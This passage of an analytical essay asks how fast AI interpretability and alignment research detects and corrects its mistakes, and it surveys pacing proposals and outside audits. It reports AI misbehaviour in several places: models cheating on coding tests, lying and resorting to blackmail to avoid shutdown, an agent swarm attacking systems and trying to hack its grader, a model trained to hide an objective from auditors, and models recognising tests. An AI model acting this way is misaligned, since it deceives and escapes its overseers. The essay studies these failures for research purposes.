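DeepMind's team acted quickly on its own evidence. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. People who had promoted sparse autoencoders were among those who tested them and gave them up, so the team had nobody in Ostwald's position to persuade. But in November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap) still counted sparse autoencoders among the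 foundations of most current interpretability tools.

### A possible error of more than six years

Sparse autoencoders are based on an older idea called superposition. According to this idea, a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must separate them before they can understand the network. The famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

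In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind that work, said in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He reexamined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 and published in 2020. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. It was the only such circuit the two had shown, and he knows of no other published example.

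The essay attributes most of the confusion to flaws in the old model's design and to weak tools. When a model of the same size is trained on the same data with later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in a modern language model have one main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

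Some other researchers are not persuaded. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

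Further evidence came within six weeks. On 10 November, Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, which supports Cammarata's view.

Five days later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) qualified the Goodfire team's result. Goodfire had kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in parts of one model, and the model's predictions got just 2.9% worse. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within that 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but many more in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the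 smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. In the model Goodfire tested, the share needed rises to about 18% when the count includes a part that Goodfire had left untouched. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate but plans to do so next.

If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers built years of work on a misreading of one example in a small model. The essay may instead be a new error, but other researchers began testing its claims almost at once.

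### How the four lags compare

| Claim | Entered the field | Evidence against it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS finds what a model knows | December 2022 | March 2023, with a proof in December 2023 | 3 to 12 months |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit a fact | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools on practical tasks | October 2023 | February 2025 | 16 months |
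| Networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron | 2020 | October 2026, in dispute | Over 6 years, if it is an error |

Three of these lags are short by the standards of medicine or biology, but they measure only the time taken to detect an error. For sparse autoencoders, detection alone took almost as long as the 1.5-year median lag that would let a field correct 90% of its errors within five years. These claims were also prominent and had known critics, so we can't infer from them how long an obscure error lasts or how many errors remain uncorrected.

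Metric learning, a field of machine learning outside alignment, shows that errors can last for years even when tests are easy to run. It trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search for one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. For about four years, papers reported large advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, reran the methods under equal conditions and found that the real gains were marginal at best.

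Earlier papers had often given the new method a better underlying network than the old one, or tuned the new method on the same images they used to score it. Anyone with the code and some computing time could have run a fair comparison. But each research group needed to beat the last published number, and few had a reason to spend months improving somebody else's old method. The promising results for sparse autoencoders likewise lasted only until somebody worked hard on the baseline.

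### Claims that today's models can't test

All four cases concern models that researchers already had, and mostly questions with known answers, so they are a poor guide to claims about AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

CCS was meant to reveal what a model knows when people don't, but Farquhar and colleagues could refute it with film reviews that anyone can judge. Failing this easy test was enough to discredit the method, but passing would have shown much less, because nobody knows the right answers in the hard cases. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on correct answers have the same problem, since someone has to supply those answers even when the model knows more than any person. They also predict that later methods will confuse a model's own knowledge with its representation of what other people believe. Experiments on current models can provide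 limited evidence about this prediction, but the most important test needs a model that does not exist yet.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* offers some reassurance about failures that benchmarks can score. Its best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of training, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that a fix can carry over to new conditions, but people could still check the larger models' behaviour, so it doesn't show that a fix would carry over to systems whose work people can't judge.

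Evidence from inside Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers can test for this today, one situation at a time, and correct a training method that fails. But if training generalises poorly, good results in the situations they tested are weak evidence about other situations, and weaker still about a more capable successor. It is unclear when the field adopted the belief that good behaviour will generalise, so a correction lag can't be calculated from Lindsey's statement.

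In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Researchers can barely test this view on current models. Hubinger already expects these models to behave well, so more good behaviour from them would not count against the worry. The decisive evidence might come only from a system that is dangerous to build, so the detection lag could extend past the decision deadline however quickly researchers respond to evidence.

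Only a few people are able to test some claims. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's findings apply to models with secret designs. Unless a company gives reviewers access, outsiders have to study open models and hope that closed ones are similar.

Researchers have responded partly by choosing questions whose answers they can check. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for measuring progress on tasks that today's models make possible and that connect to a concrete safety goal. One example is work on Claude's awareness of being tested, where simply adjusting the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. This approach should shorten correction lags on the questions it covers, but it may also leave fewer people working on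 the questions where errors are hardest to notice.

### Does the field talk mainly to itself?

Critics say alignment researchers make their errors harder to find by avoiding the ordinary channels of science. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small community, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share employers, funders, friends and homes. Many publish on the forum LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members must earn the trust of existing ones. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

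The criticism is partly about who gets to object. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish in the usual places. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports this complaint, because the linear probes that beat them date from at least 2016. A reviewer from an older field might have asked sooner for a comparison with probes.

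A close community can also share a bias. A paper quoted in Transformer compares current studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that researchers who already expect rogue behaviour may read too much into ambiguous results. This would be a directional error in Agley and colleagues' sense, and more studies by like-minded people would not average it away.

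One objection to relying on journals and conferences is that they are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research group FAR.AI, says people have usually seen a conference's major papers online before it starts.

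The dated cases support the claim about speed. Forum critics questioned CCS within weeks and had evidence against it within months, well before the formal proof. Farquhar and colleagues cite three of these critics' posts, so the criticism also reached the academic literature. Kantamneni and colleagues made their negative results public in February 2025, about five months before the conference that published them.

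Quick criticism helped less with superposition, which researchers discussed in papers and on forums for six years. Cammarata, who helped find the original circuit, shared the interpretation that the essay now calls a mistake. Quick criticism works best when at least one reader doubts the claim, and if Cammarata is right, hardly anyone who looked at the evidence doubted this one. A fast reply can also go unread. inneratom-ai posted a request for objections, particularly from Goodfire, and received no comments in the first days.

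Forum users can't check results that companies withhold. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications, and that colleagues avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's downsides had to meet a much higher bar than claims about how good AI will be. If this is typical, companies are more likely to withhold results that would expose a mistaken belief that a system is safe.

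## Is ordinary self-correction enough for alignment?

In the dated cases from interpretability, researchers tested a claim on models they already had, and nobody was harmed while the error went uncorrected. Some alignment researchers expect mistakes to remain this harmless as AI improves. Others think the mistakes that matter most will be fatal, or will stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. A third view is that the field could correct its errors if AI development slowed down enough.

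### Failing often and learning from it

Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Transformer quotes his main reason, which is that people can fail at alignment many times, survive and learn from it. With the details he adds in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the argument runs:

1. Building a leading model takes so much capital, and models improve so gradually during training, that no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else.
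2. So when a model turns out to be misaligned, its developers survive the failure and can study it.
3. They use what they learn, along with the well-behaved models they already have, to supervise and train the next model.
4. Progress is smooth, so the next model is only somewhat more capable and the old methods need only modest changes.

Leike's evidence that self-correction works comes from Anthropic's own models. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how models from early 2025 cheated on coding tests and lied, and how most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic then added training data and exercises aimed at this misbehaviour, and it fell to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Sonnet 4.5 came out 130 days after Claude Opus 4.

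Leike relies mainly on automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A second AI model then judges the transcript. A model that recognises the test might behave well only during it. Anthropic used models' internal workings to estimate how much of the improvement this explained, and concluded that it was only a small part. It also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned.

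On this view, developers never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and people can still read and understand work at that level. But Leike is less confident than Garriga-Alonso about what comes next. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", and that once they can't understand a model's actions, improving it will be like raising a score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust. His team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge.

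Garriga-Alonso argues that today's models, which some worry are too weak for us to learn much from, are also too weak to hide a plot. He says nobody has seen them scheming to take over the world in the reasoning they write out before answering, and he asks why they would suddenly start. This is decent evidence about the models he describes, but it applies to later ones only if their written reasoning stays just as revealing.

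Learning from failures also requires researchers to agree on what the failures mean. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence raises the hope that consensus about AI risk, like everything else, could be "dragged along at the speed of AI". Science is normally slow because it demands evidence strong enough to persuade people who start from very different views. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach something like a consensus. But AI researchers get new models to test all the time, and they already have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards.

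But the same essay describes a randomised trial by METR in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test late-2025 tools, the experiment broke down because participants left or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Researchers may have only just agreed about one generation of models when the next arrives. Fast agreement would also shorten only the acceptance lag. It wouldn't help with a problem nobody has detected, and a field can agree that a danger exists long before it knows how to remove it.

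### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that people could work out which alignment ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edition of a list he first published in 2022, he argues that they will have neither.

A sufficiently capable misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake and try again. Developers therefore have to develop and test their methods on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then rely on the same methods for one that could. The stronger system has options that the weaker ones lacked, such as successfully deceiving its operators, so new problems may appear and ones that developers thought they had fixed may come back.

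Yudkowsky offers a rough guess at how many problems will appear late. One of them is a system that deliberately behaves well to fool its programmers. If we know nothing else about the order in which problems arise, we might place this one in the middle, so about half would first appear after it. Nobody has seen the full list of problems, and the guess doesn't tell us how hard the late ones would be. Catching a weak model in an early form of deception lets researchers start work on it sooner, but it may also mean that the problems that come after it are closer.

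Time is short because other developers catch up. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders hold back, they only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

One way to work around the lack of retries is to produce the dangerous problems early, in models too weak to do damage. Yudkowsky thinks this helps to the extent that researchers predict which problems will arise, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work when the real ones appear. Alignment researchers now do this with "model organisms", named after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. They set up an artificial environment, see whether they can get a real model to misbehave in it, and test remedies. Hubinger, in a passage quoted by Transformer, writes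 that the method is powerful because it lets researchers iterate. It can shorten the detection lag a great deal, but mainly for problems somebody has already thought of.

### Problems that testing does not reveal

Even a failure that isn't fatal can go uncorrected. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes normal engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that if this loop works for alignment, we probably survive, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Someone could accept this advice about where effort is useful and still think the loop will probably work.

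Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, and customers get the same faults without any warning. Wentworth thinks a common way of training AI models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same defect. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This removes faults the raters notice and favours faults they overlook, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

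To see how this affects Leike's evidence, suppose a model has 100 kinds of bad behaviour and an audit can detect 80 of them. Further training eliminates 70 of the 80 and makes the other 10 too subtle for the audit to detect. The number of problems the audit finds falls from 80 to zero. The model is much safer, since it has 30 problems instead of 100. But all 30 are hidden from the audit, up from 20 before the further training. Leike's other evidence, including separate tests and users' impressions, makes it less likely that the improvement is an illusion, but it can't show that no problems remain.

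In Wentworth's other examples, nobody hides anything. Someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage and gets one that works perfectly. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so no test checks for this. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory trial would have confirmed it, but the damage to people took decades to show up, after large numbers had been exposed.

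An expert adviser doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI system warns that the powder will explode, and another offers a harmless explanation. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and the obvious experiment is dangerous.

Wentworth also answers the objection that organisations have always had incentives to hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century abilities. This reply is persuasive only if AI makes mistakes large enough to cause extinction possible, which is much the same premise that Yudkowsky's argument depends on.

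### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that people learn from failures they can see and survive. The chance of success therefore depends on how many failures developers catch. Suppose they build ten generations of AI, and each has a 5% chance of a serious alignment failure that, if uncaught, ruins everything that follows. If developers catch none of these failures, the chance of getting through all ten generations is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%. If they catch and repair four out of five, the risk in each generation falls to 1% and the chance of success rises to 90%. If they do this for the first five generations but catch nothing in the last five, because the models have become too hard to understand, the chance of success is 74%.

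In this example, Garriga-Alonso expects something like the 90% case, in which each aligned model helps to check the next. Yudkowsky expects the checks to fail just when the stakes are highest, so his estimate of the risk for later generations would be far above 5%. Which of them is right depends on whether people can see and reverse failures, and whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

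A failure in 2026 had the first two features. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and investigators could study what had happened, which fits Garriga-Alonso's argument. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The incident came months after Leike described falling misalignment, which suggests that good results in one set of tests may not extend to large groups of agents at work.

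Whether lessons carry over is the hardest of the three to check. Steady success from one generation to the next is evidence that they do, but several researchers expect conditions to change once people can no longer follow what the models are doing. Transformer reports that Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, agree that overseeing systems smarter than people remains unsolved. So there is a good case that ordinary self-correction is enough for the failures developers have seen so far, but for systems that people can't follow, the case depends on extrapolating from past success, which even Leike is unwilling to rely on.

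### Buying time for correction

If correction is possible but slow, one option is to postpone the deadline. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared learning about dangerous AI from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that lessons from today's models will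 apply to models built after the slowdown. If Yudkowsky is right that many of the worst problems don't appear in weaker systems, the extra time would help less.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this could grow over time. The promise covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic could still use a new model for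 safety research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waiting 60 days after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. The delay is short because companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

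### Which corrections would fit into 60 to 90 days?

Some checks could be done within 90 days. METR's investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, which fits within 90 days but not 60. The first good evidence against CCS, a method for extracting a model's latent knowledge, took about three months. People can find a wrong sign in a proof or a loophole in a coding test within a day. The tests that produced evidence against causal tracing and sparse autoencoders took 11 and 16 months, but nobody was working to a deadline, and a company studying its own model could probably move faster. Under the simple model of correction used earlier, 90 days would remove about 16% of errors with a median lag of one year and about 4% of those with a median lag of four years.

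It isn't clear that Anthropic's repair of the blackmail problem would have fitted into the initial waiting period, since 130 days separated the two releases. But under Amodei's proposal, the repair doesn't have to be finished within that period. If evaluators find a serious problem on day 50, the agency can extend the wait while developers work on it. The initial period only has to be long enough for evaluators to detect the problem and for the agency to accept the evidence. A short wait is therefore much more useful if officials are willing to extend it on incomplete evidence.

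A 90-day wait would do little about errors with weak feedback. A harm like that of leaded petrol would still be invisible on day 90, and so would a mistaken assumption shared by everyone running the tests. If the wait ends automatically unless somebody finds a problem, the problems that are hardest to detect are the most likely to get through. Suppose also that a model would sabotage research only when designing its own successor. The rule forbids that use during the wait, so evaluators would have to rely on simulated research tasks, which the model might recognise as tests.

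Wei Dai is concerned with errors that could not be corrected during any wait of this kind. Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that a pause to make AI safer would not address a deeper problem, that people aren't fit to build, oversee or set the goals of very powerful AI. He thinks they lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. He also thinks they are easy to manipulate and that much of what drives them is competition for status. He proposes that humanity hold off building extremely powerful technologies while it tries to correct these flaws, a long process that may not succeed.

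Dai presents this partly as an alternative to the Long Reflection, the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that humanity think carefully about its future before making irreversible choices. Ord replied that he sees the two as parts of the same thing. They may disagree about the order. In Ord's book, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then reflects, while Dai thinks people can't be secure until they have largely corrected their flaws, because overconfidence might lead them to stop reflecting too early.

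Dai is hopeful because people have made moral and philosophical progress over a very long time, for reasons he calls mysterious. As with Peirce's guarantee, there is no date by which the process must succeed. Success would also be hard to recognize, since people would be judging their progress with the same abilities that Dai considers faulty. One reader replied that other people with different blind spots usually correct such errors. If so, keeping many independent groups arguing would help, whether or not anyone could agree on a long delay.

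### Objections to slowing down

Several critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but believes making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

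The length of the delay also determines who has to agree to it. American companies might be able to wait a few months without losing their lead over Chinese ones. Lifland says that lead is far too short for a delay of many years, which would probably require a deal with China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If no deal is possible, the countries willing to wait may give up their lead without making the technology any safer. Lifland argues that the United States should then resume development, but as slowly as it can without falling behind.

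Delay also harms people who need what AI might provide. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay might lead to many deaths. How strongly this counts against a delay depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of disaster, and on whether companies could keep using existing models for medicine in the meantime. The proposed wait would allow this, since it restricts only the use of new models to improve later ones.

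According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. He had told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". People who support regulation can also distrust the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to act but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

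The charge of capture is more plausible for compulsory audits and risk assessments than for the waiting period. Audits and assessments cost money, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. The waiting period would mainly hold back whoever has the most capable model, giving rivals time to catch up. Even if the companies do stand to gain from the plan, a wait might still expose errors. Their gain would be a good reason to have someone other than the companies decide which models the rules cover and when a wait can end.

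Whether Sacks's alternative would work depends on the same facts that Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky disagree about. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thinks companies are free to slow themselves down, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of government approval. Liability gives a company a reason to look for faults before release, because it may have to pay for them afterwards. But a court can award damages only after somebody has suffered a harm, traced it to a product and survived to sue. Liability may be enough for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it deters much less when harms take decades to notice or when the damages would far exceed what the company could pay. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

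## Do red teams and outside audits find errors sooner?

A waiting period helps only if somebody uses it to look for mistakes. Red-teaming, or assigning people to look for faults in a system, plan or research claim, is the most direct way to do this. Auditors of AI companies have found real faults within about three months, with very few staff. It is harder to say whether they find errors sooner than ordinary science would, because testing this would require leaving similar errors unaudited and measuring how long they last.

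### Attacking a model and attacking a claim

Red-teamers try to make a model do something its developers don't want. If they succeed, others can read the transcript and see that the model can behave that way.

People who red-team a research claim look for ways the conclusion could be false even if the results are accurate. They might rerun the analysis, try a simpler explanation or check whether the cited sources support the text. Fabien Roger red-teamed CCS, the method for reading off what a model knows, by building several different probes that all met its criterion. The flaw lay in the step from a good probe score to a claim about the model's knowledge, so attacking the language model would not have exposed it.

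Red teams and outside audits both shorten the detection lag, but for different errors. A company can test a model thoroughly and still reason badly about the results, and only a review of the reasoning will catch that. Such a review can also shorten the acceptance lag, because the reviewers can question the people who made the claim. For instance, METR's staff got responses to more than two dozen questions while reviewing one of Anthropic's reports, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Neither red teams nor audits do much to shorten the spread lag, since somebody still has to correct the manuals and review articles that repeat the error.

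### A fault planted on purpose

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately put a fault in a language model to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the model to please the automated scoring systems that guide training, even where those systems reward the wrong thing, and to hide this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

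Three of the teams found it. They had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer can, and did not find it.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, although only one team had restricted access, and its failure might have had other causes. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The rate matters because a company will want to be reassured by an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that auditors never raise false alarms. A clean audit then lowers the chance to 2.7% if auditors catch 75% of such faults, but only to 8.2% if they catch 20%.

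The rate for natural faults could well be at the lower end. People in an auditing game have good reason to suspect a fault, and the organisers can tell them whether they have found it. In ordinary work, nobody knows whether there is a fault to find or whether they have found it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an example that Anthropic itself disclosed. The company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, and the discovery led it to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

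### Rivals testing each other's models

Also in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic's tests placed models in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long exchanges, to look for behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing would probably miss. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic wants other companies to compare findings because "no single research team" can explore all the ways to design these scenarios. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally performed well. OpenAI's o3 did better on alignment than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

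Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that a rival's model behaved better, which makes that result more believable. But the public was already using these models, so the exercise could only limit how much longer any mistake about them lasted.

A second tester adds more when it misses different faults from the first. If two companies each miss half of all faults, independently of each other, together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss half, and the second round of tests raises confidence without finding anything new. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models in broadly similar ways and recruit from the same small community, so if each missed half, together they would probably miss between a quarter and a half.

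### Paying people to check papers

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with very high public debt grow much more slowly. Three years later a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce the result and found a spreadsheet error. The psychologist Malte Elson, quoted in Dementia Researcher, says that because of this and two other errors, the conclusions were weaker than they had first appeared. Reinhart and Rogoff supplied their data and admitted the errors but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound. Elson complains that the discovery depended on luck, since nobody had the job of checking.

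The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme, which Elson leads, pays reviewers to look for errors in the code, statistics and references of highly cited papers, starting with the social and behavioural sciences. Reviewers earn more for more serious errors. The programme copies the software industry's bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report faults.

Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports a plan to review more than 100 papers in four years, paying reviewers at least $285 if they find nothing, more than $1,000 for significant errors, and a further $2,835 if the review leads to a recommendation to retract. In a *Nature* article that Slashdot excerpts, Elson describes the rates slightly differently, as a base of up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) plus a bonus for errors.

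At $1,100 a paper, checking 100 papers would cost $110,000 before bonuses. If one in ten had a serious error, each discovery would cost about $11,000, far less than a research group spends in a year building on a false result. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and the case for the programme depends on the real rate. The abstract of *ERЯOR*, a University of Zurich talk about the programme, lists estimating the ratio of benefits to costs as one of the programme's two main goals.

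According to The Transmitter, though, a paper's authors must agree to take part. Authors who suspect a problem are presumably less likely to agree, so the programme may underestimate how common errors are and miss some of the worst. It also selects papers that are already highly cited, so other researchers have built on them before the review begins. A reviewer who checks the code and the references can confirm that a paper does what it claims without asking whether the whole field is measuring the wrong thing.

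### Reviewing a company's account of its own risks

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to the errors that matter for alignment. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so a mistake in a report could affect decisions.

Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

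METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Finding the bad argument was still useful, because a company might otherwise use it again for a model that really is dangerous.

The August report contained a subtler fault. When the report came out on 14 August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the company's position that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR's staff could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97,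 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR published this on 5 November, 83 days after the report. Until then, someone who read only the public version could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought it might have passed two. Arguably there was no error to correct, because 1.97 is less than two. Anthropic's staff had the fuller estimate from the start, so the delay affected legislators, journalists and other companies.

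Much of that delay was avoidable. METR's access began on 12 August, two days before the report came out, and a review completed before publication would have kept the weaker version from reaching readers. Anthropic had shared drafts before, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both the pilot report and the review changed in the process.

The review was part of the larger study in which METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny, the study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year, and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evidence seems to have changed the auditors' minds, since Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards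 Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, good access can overcome auditors' mistaken expectations, at least when the data clearly contradict them.

Anthropic accepted the findings quickly. White, its head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with them (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee had also asked about the redactions, but White refused to supply the unredacted report or the missing information, acknowledging that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Sceptical legislators who can't see the evidence have a fair reason to withhold judgement, which could lengthen the acceptance lag among the people who would write the rules.

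### Evaluators inside the companies

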